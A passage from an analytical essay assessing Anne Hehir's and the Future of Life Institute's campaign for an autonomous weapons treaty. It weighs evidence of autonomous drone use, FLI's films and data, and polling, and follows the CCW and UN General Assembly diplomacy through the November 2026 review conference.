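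The case is still far stronger than the Libyan one, because it has a date, named victims, recovered hardware, and software that specialists could read. It also fits a pattern of reported tests. Ukraine says Russia has been testing such drones over Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, and a former Ukrainian defence minister has said Ukraine is running its own tests in Crimea.

This attack fits the case for Hehir's treaty less neatly. The software was apparently targeting tanks of gas, so a ban on weapons that target people would not have covered it. The ban on weapons outside meaningful human control might have, since nobody could call the drone back. But a person had already decided to attack a petrol station in a city, and a remotely piloted drone could have killed the same three people.

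A podcast reissued an interview with Hehir in response to the strike. She had recorded it before the attack, so she argues for a treaty but does not analyze the wreckage.

### How anyone can tell

Three months before the strike, Hehir had written about how hard such cases are to prove. Since 2024 she and Maggie Munro, FLI's communications strategist, have written The Autonomous Weapons Newsletter for policymakers, journalists and diplomats. *Welcome back to The Autonomous Weapons Newsletter!* (Munro and Hehir, 2026), the April 2026 edition, argues that nobody outside an army can fully know whether it has used AI unless the military itself confirms it. Even the manufacturer's word is not enough, because a weapon may have several levels of autonomy and only the user knows which one was switched on.

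They did suggest some clues: an unusually large number of attacks, a swarm, and a drone that keeps flying and attacking without a stable data link or GPS signal. The drones over Zaporizhzhia fit the last clue well. The number of attacks is a weaker clue, because targeting software can produce a long list of targets for ordinary pilots and gunners to hit.

The wreckage in Zaporizhzhia suggests that Munro and Hehir were slightly too pessimistic. Russia confirmed nothing, but investigators learned a good deal from an unencrypted computer. An army that wants to hide its weapons' autonomy can easily encrypt their computers.

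By this standard, Hehir should have made her 2024 claims more cautiously. In its handbook, published that August, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) was more careful than she was in the interview. It acknowledged that independently verified accounts of use were limited, and turned to the companies that make the weapons, which it could document better.

### Autonomous Weapons Watch

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) records those companies and their products in a public database called Autonomous Weapons Watch, which it describes as a collection of "the most concerning autonomous weapons being developed and sold today", on land, at sea and in the air. FLI's short descriptions of the database do not include criteria for inclusion or a total number of entries. They also credit no individual researchers, so Hehir's share in building it is unclear. Her documented role is announcing new entries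 in the newsletter with Munro.

In April 2025 Munro and Hehir presented a batch of weapons that included a football-sized drone that crashes into its target and an AI-equipped version of the Spear 3, a missile from the European company MBDA. They saw a trend towards missiles that seek out their own targets, and noted that these seem to fly too fast for anyone to control from a distance. A missile's autonomy depends on whether it can pick a different target on the way, not on its speed alone, because a pilot may have chosen the target before firing.

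A manufacturer's description often cannot settle that question. Companies have reason to exaggerate autonomy when seeking buyers and to play it down after a scandal, and STM has described the Kargu in both ways. Academic researchers have the same difficulty. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2023) covers 24 loitering munitions from around the world and relies partly on manufacturers' brochures and press releases, which are much more useful for finding out what is for sale than what a weapon did in a war.

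The most prominent use of FLI's data came in May 2025, before UN talks in New York, when Reuters reported that FLI's experts had tracked the deployment of about 200 autonomous weapon systems across Ukraine, the Middle East and Africa. Reuters also reported that Russia had sent some 3,000 Veter drones to Ukraine. The article, which KSL carried, did not name Hehir or the database.

The 200 presumably counts models, or models in particular places. It cannot count individual weapons, since there were 3,000 Veters alone. Reuters also described the Veter as "capable of" detecting and attacking targets autonomously, which doesn't show how often any of the 3,000 did so. In November 2026, AFP's *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* still described autonomous weapons as not yet in widespread use, although analysts had noted that Russia had deployed them in Ukraine and the United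 States in Iran. Both reports can be right if armies own many weapons with an autonomous mode but seldom switch it on. FLI's figures are good evidence that the technology has spread, but readers could easily mistake them for evidence that machines are making thousands of decisions to kill.

### What goes into the newsletter

The newsletter has a similar tendency to conflate different things. Its February 2025 edition reported, under the heading of autonomous weapons in the news, that short-range drones had caused more civilian casualties in Ukraine in the previous month than any other weapon. UN monitors had attributed up to 70% of the casualties in some areas to these drones. But the drones are not autonomous, because a pilot steers them using an onboard camera.

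Early in 2026 the American AI company Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War use its systems for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The government labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and more than 1,000 Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic. Munro and Hehir were more exacting about the company's position than much of the press. They pointed out that Anthropic did not oppose fully autonomous weapons in the future and had reportedly entered a Pentagon contest for drone swarms. They concluded that governments, not one company, should set the limits.

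The newsletter has also appeared irregularly. Hehir and Munro produced eleven editions by the end of May 2025, then none until April 2026, by which time the dispute over Anthropic and the war in Iran had made military AI front-page news.

### The Slaughterbots films

FLI reached a far larger audience with *Slaughterbots*, a fictional film it made with the AI researcher Stuart Russell in 2017, five years before Hehir joined. The film opens with an executive on stage presenting a palm-sized drone. The drone recognises a face, flies at a dummy and fires an explosive charge into its forehead. News reports then show unknown attackers using swarms of these drones to kill American senators from one party, and later students who had shared a political video. Russell warns at the end that the technology already exists in separate pieces. Campaigners showed the film to diplomats at the CCW talks in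 Geneva that November, and millions of people watched it online.

The sequel, *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()*, came out shortly before the CCW's review conference of December 2021 and also predates Hehir's campaign. It takes place after the weapons have spread from armies to criminals and anyone else who wants to attack a particular group. FLI used it to build support for the two-part treaty the Red Cross had proposed.

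In *Artificial Escalation* (2023), the American and Chinese armed forces have built AI into their command systems, including those for nuclear weapons. During a crisis over Taiwan, events move too fast for officers to work out what is happening, and the crisis ends in disaster. Hehir was already at FLI when the film came out, and her account of a drone war in the Taiwan Strait the following spring had much the same plot. But the film is about decisions in command centres, so a treaty on autonomous weapons would not prevent most of what happens in it.

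Hehir's clearest connection is with a fourth film, *Slaughterbots and the urgent fight to stop them*, which she and Munro announced in April 2025. It is closer to a documentary. UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu, Sierra Leone's foreign minister and Austria's head of disarmament gave interviews about the movement for a treaty. The film came out a few weeks before the New York talks.

The films also gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) a problematic name for the weapons. FLI's page about autonomous weapons is headlined "Slaughterbots are here", but the definition below it covers only weapons that kill human targets. The drone in Zaporizhzhia, the best case so far, was apparently looking for propane tanks. In November 2024 Munro and Hehir recommended a study by Lex International, another group that works on these weapons, on how media images reinforce inaccurate beliefs about them. Discussion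 of that problem should include FLI's own films.

### Paul Scharre's objections

The best-known criticism of the first film came from Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had led the drafting of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. In IEEE Spectrum in December 2017, Scharre accepted that terrorists could attack people with small drones. But he thought the film's scenario depended on several bad assumptions: that governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction and then fail to keep them away from terrorists, that the terrorists could organise huge coordinated attacks, and that nobody would have developed an effective defence. Scharre also doubted that a treaty would stop terrorists, who could build simple drones from commercial parts.

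Russell replied in the same magazine a month later, with Max Tegmark and two FLI colleagues. They mainly argued that if nobody has to steer each drone, a handful of people can launch as many as they can buy. They said a treaty could stop factories from making millions of these drones, and that terrorists could not get large numbers any other way.

Mass production now looks much more plausible than it did in 2017. Russia and Ukraine each make small attack drones in the millions, and both have used them against people as well as vehicles. Most still need a pilot, so the number of trained operators limits how many can fly at once. If cheap modules like those in Zaporizhzhia become reliable, that limit will disappear, as Russell and the others feared.

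Scharre was right about defences. Both armies stop many drones by jamming radio links and hanging nets over roads, although jamming doesn't work against a drone that needs no link. No terrorist group has carried out anything like the attacks in the film. The real weapons are also much clumsier than the fictional ones. In Zaporizhzhia, some of the drones failed to explode, and the one that killed three people had flown into a wall. Killing particular senators would require a far more accurate weapon, but an attacker who didn't care who died could already use what Russia has.

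### What the public thinks

Each edition of the newsletter includes the claim that "most people are terrified" of algorithms that make life-and-death decisions. FLI's handbook similarly claims that the "vast majority" of people reject the practice as unethical when polled. The largest poll found less opposition than these claims suggest. Ipsos surveyed roughly 19,000 adults in 28 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in late 2020 and early 2021, and found that 62% opposed the use of autonomous weapons in war, 21% supported it and the rest were unsure.

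Ipsos described the weapons in its survey as selecting and attacking targets without human intervention, and distinguished them from drones whose targets humans choose. That is a fair description, close to the one diplomats use. But Ipsos asked how people felt about using the weapons without mentioning any military benefit or what a rival might do. It also surveyed people online, which leaves out many rural or less educated people in poorer countries.

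Those omissions matter because opinions change with context. Michael Horowitz, who later worked on the West Point study, tested this on Americans in an experiment published in 2016. Opposition fell when he presented autonomous weapons as a way to protect American troops or told respondents that other countries were developing them.

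## The diplomatic route from Geneva to the General Assembly

Hehir has long doubted that the CCW can produce a treaty. In April 2024 she told Axios that Russia and some other military states were holding the convention "hostage" through its consensus rule, and that the issue should go to the UN General Assembly.

### The consensus rule

In practice, countries reach consensus without voting. The chair proposes a text, and it passes unless a party objects. Hehir described consensus as a rule that every member has to vote in agreement, but a country that dislikes a text can let it through by keeping quiet. A single objection can also stop a text that the other 127 countries want.

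CCW parties held their first informal meeting on autonomous weapons in 2014 and created the Group of Governmental Experts in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. At the review conference of December 2021, many states wanted to open treaty talks, but others, including Russia, India and the United States, did not. The following March, Russia refused to accept the agenda of an expert meeting, and delegates spent much of the meeting in informal talks. "Hostage" is a fair word for what Russia did, but it understates the other opponents' responsibility, because a government that agrees with Russia can stay silent and let Russia take the blame.

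The rule can also produce a treaty that military powers join. In 1995, CCW parties banned lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them in war. The United States, Russia and China are bound by that protocol, which had 111 parties in May 2026, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). But no army depended on blinding lasers, so the major powers gave up very little by accepting the ban.

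### Were the votes already there?

The General Assembly has 193 members, 65 more than the CCW. Hehir said many of the extra countries are in Asia and Africa, where she expects armed forces to use these weapons. The Assembly can pass a resolution that convenes a negotiating conference and sets its rules. If those rules allow voting, no single country can stop the conference from adopting a treaty, though the treaty binds only the countries that join it.

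"You just need a two-thirds majority," Hehir told Axios. "Which we already have." At the time, the Assembly had voted on autonomous weapons only once, in December 2023, when 152 countries were in favour and four against. But that resolution only asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and write a report. The United States voted for it while opposing a treaty, so not all 152 countries were voting for treaty talks.

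Hehir put the number of treaty supporters at "over a hundred". Two-thirds of the full membership is 129, but abstentions don't count, so fewer votes can be enough. In 2016 the Assembly opened talks on a nuclear weapons ban with 113 votes in favour, 35 against and 13 abstentions, which was well over two-thirds of the votes cast. Hehir might well have won a similar vote in 2024, but the Assembly had not held one.

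| Year | First Committee (for–against–abstaining) | Full Assembly (for–against–abstaining) | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | A report on governments' views |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Consultations in New York in 2025 |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | That the CCW finish its draft elements |
| 2026 | 163–5–9 | Expected in December | That CCW parties move to negotiations |

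The First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes on each resolution before the full Assembly does. Its requests have become stronger without losing many votes. In its 2025 resolution, the committee asked the CCW to finish its work "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). On 29 October 2026, it called on CCW parties to start negotiating an instrument. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against, and China abstained.

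The 2026 vote is the best support so far for Hehir's claim, but it isn't enough to establish it. The 163 countries asked for negotiations inside the CCW, where the United States and Russia would each have a veto. Some of the 163 might not want talks that the major powers boycott. Japan, for example, told the UN in 2024 that it wanted effective rules rather than legally binding ones, and that countries with advanced technology had to take part.

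### Six conferences and a meeting in New York

While the CCW was making little progress, several governments held separate conferences. In Costa Rica in February 2023, Latin American and Caribbean states adopted the Belén Communiqué, which called for urgent negotiations on a binding instrument. The Caribbean Community made a similar declaration in Trinidad and Tobago that September, as did West African states in Sierra Leone in April 2024. Meetings in Luxembourg in April 2023 and the Philippines that December were mainly for discussion and did not produce a joint demand for a treaty.

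The largest conference took place in Vienna at the end of April 2024, with more than 140 states. Austria, as chair, published a summary that supported a treaty, but the summary did not commit the other governments. Jaan Tallinn, one of FLI's founders, gave a keynote speech. Hehir's role in the six conferences is unclear.

Most of the countries behind the three regional declarations have no autonomous weapons industry to protect. They had little to lose by signing, but the declarations gave the treaty's supporters whole blocs of votes. Stop Killer Robots' *Regional and global conferences and other initiatives related to LAWS* (2025) credits such efforts with moving the issue beyond Geneva.

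It made that statement on 12 May 2025, at the start of two days of consultations in New York. This was the first meeting on autonomous weapons that the General Assembly had convened, and countries outside the CCW could attend. Fox News reported that the meeting was closed to the public and that Guterres repeated his call for a binding agreement by 2026. The meeting had no power to open negotiations. Human Rights Watch counted 96 countries there, about half of the UN's members, although 166 had voted for the resolution that set it up.

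### The last months before the review conference

The experts in Geneva were meanwhile working under their first three-year mandate. The states party to the CCW had asked them to finish by the end of 2026 and preferably a year earlier, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft. The following March, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told Reuters (2026) that technology would overtake them if they waited.

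On 25 August 2026, Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric of the Red Cross issued a joint appeal. Their first, in 2023, had asked states to finish negotiating a treaty by the end of 2026, a deadline that delegates were still citing two years later, according to UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*. With four months left, states had not started negotiating. The new appeal still backed the CCW, the forum that Hehir had called blocked. It said the coming CCW conference "offers the clearest path available" to binding rules, as Keaten (2026) reported in *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

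The experts held their final session the following week. In den Bosch reminded them that their task was to agree on elements of an instrument, "nothing less, but also nothing more", according to a UN (2026) transcript. They adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. Its definition of an autonomous weapon excludes cases in which a person has chosen the specific target and the time of the attack. Under the report, armed forces should keep the weapons under human command and limit their use, much as in the draft that Docherty reviewed. They should also be able to switch the weapons off, but only as far as feasible.

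The report contains neither of the bans Hehir wants. The Red Cross said in a working paper that the experts had failed to agree on specific prohibitions or restrictions and had mostly restated general principles of the law of war. A ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but did not make it into the final text. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) calls the report "heavily watered-down" and blames those two countries. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the Red Cross made a similar complaint about the report's content.

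Supporters of a treaty decided to use the report anyway. On 23 September, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) cosponsored a forum at Nigeria House in New York with the governments of Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Mexico, Nigeria and the Philippines, as well as the Red Cross, the UN's human rights office and The Elders, a group of former world leaders. According to FLI, more than 70 states had by then said they were willing to start negotiations at the November conference.

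Hehir exaggerated when she told the forum's organisers that states had "already agreed by consensus to a draft text". They had agreed on elements that could go into a text, under a mandate that deliberately left open whether it would be binding. Austria's foreign minister, Beate Meinl-Reisinger, spoke more precisely of "elements for a future instrument". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, gave the most useful defence of the report when she called it "the floor" and not the ceiling. The report was a reasonable starting point for negotiations, but its opponents had not agreed to negotiate.

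Asking the CCW again made some sense, even for people who expected it to fail. A treaty made there would be more likely to include the major powers, and another failure would make it easier to persuade cautious governments to negotiate elsewhere.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Delegates at the review conference considered three main proposals. In a working paper of 4 November, the United States argued for a non-binding document because it would be easier to update and would not have to wait for ratification. It wanted a first version by the end of 2029. Austria, Brazil and five other countries wanted a draft treaty within a year, with 25 days of talks in 2027. A third proposal, which became the main one, would have given negotiators until 2028 to draft a binding protocol, with 15 days of meetings a year.

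Russia blocked the agenda on the first morning, 16 November, in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, according to Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official cited in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026). The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and talked informally all week. Even so, by midweek Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument, though the figure seems to include some that were only open to the idea.

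Løvold followed the changes in wording. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol". On Friday afternoon delegates were considering a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone seemed to understand. During the night the treaty's supporters gave up the word "protocol" and accepted an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.

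At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the text read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer promised a treaty, but Russia reportedly objected both to negotiating and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone. The final document does not name the objectors, so accounts of who blocked what come from people in or near the closed meeting.

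The change of verb matters less than it seems. In 2019 the General Assembly, acting on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later it adopted a binding treaty. But unlike the CCW's new mandate, that committee's mandate specified from the start that the result would be a convention. The CCW's experts will instead recommend in 2028 whether the parties should adopt their text as a binding protocol. They must agree on that recommendation by consensus too, so Russia or the United States can block it.

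States did gain a mandate for the experts to write the instrument itself, rather than only assemble elements of it as before. The experts will meet for ten days a year, as the United States had proposed, beginning on 1 March 2027. They have until 2028 to report, a year less than the United States wanted for its non-binding document.

Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), called the result an "empty agreement" that would drag out discussions for years. In an FLI statement, he asked frustrated states to take the issue "to an assembly where their voices will be heard". The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the conference, called the mandate "a significant step forward" (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate but saw the number of states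 in favour as a strong signal. Hehir does not seem to have published a reaction.

Switzerland is right that writing a text is progress, but Tegmark has the better argument about where it will lead. The extra two years won't give Russia or the United States any new reason to accept binding rules, and both can wait. A credible threat by the other states to negotiate elsewhere is the main thing that could put pressure on them.

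### Treaties made without the major powers

Campaigners have won weapons bans outside the CCW before. In 1996 its parties agreed on weak limits on landmines, and Canada invited states that wanted a full ban to negotiate one separately. They finished in less than a year, and 122 countries signed the treaty in December 1997. After the CCW failed to open talks on a cluster munitions treaty in 2006, Norway started the Oslo Process, and 107 countries adopted a ban in 2008. Rauf expects interest in a similar process for autonomous weapons if the CCW makes no progress by 2028.

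Hehir's plan is closer to what happened with the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it in March 2013 at a UN conference where adoption required consensus. A few days later, its supporters took the finished text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to three. The Assembly can therefore adopt a treaty that a few states have blocked elsewhere, but supporters of Hehir's treaty would first need to negotiate a text.

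The nuclear weapons ban went through the General Assembly from start to finish. Negotiators adopted it in July 2017 by 122 votes to one, seven months after the Assembly approved the talks. None of the nine nuclear-armed countries has joined. The United States, Russia and China have also stayed out of the landmine and cluster munition treaties, and there is little reason to expect Russia or the United States to join an autonomous weapons treaty they tried to prevent.

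The Japanese report explains why this worries some governments. If Japan joined and China, Russia and North Korea did not, the treaty would restrict Japan's weapons but not theirs. A country in that position may reasonably prefer a weaker agreement that its neighbours accept.

Supporters reply that a treaty can stigmatise a weapon even in countries that never sign. The United States made almost no use of antipersonnel mines in the three decades after the 1991 Gulf War, although it did not join the treaty banning them. In 2016 Textron, the last American maker of cluster munitions, said it would stop making them. Hehir told Axios that people should know which governments are pursuing autonomous weapons, "so that when a treaty comes, we can hold them accountable".

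The stigma against landmines and cluster munitions has been much weaker since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which all border Russia, decided to leave the landmine treaty, and Lithuania also left the cluster munitions treaty. These countries had accepted the stigma for years but stopped when they felt threatened.

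Autonomous weapons would be harder to stigmatise than either. Anyone can recognise a landmine, but a drone that chose its own target may look like one flown by a pilot, so the public often won't know whom to blame. Armies also value drones far more than they valued mines in 1997. A treaty would probably have more effect on companies and banks in the countries that joined, which could no longer make or finance the banned weapons.

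A treaty would also affect America's allies. A NATO member that joined would have to decide whether its troops could fight beside American forces that used autonomous weapons against people. The cluster munitions treaty lets members take part in joint operations with countries outside it, as long as they do not use the banned weapons themselves or expressly ask for their use when the choice of weapon is theirs. A similar clause would make it easier for allies to join, but also for the United States to continue as before.
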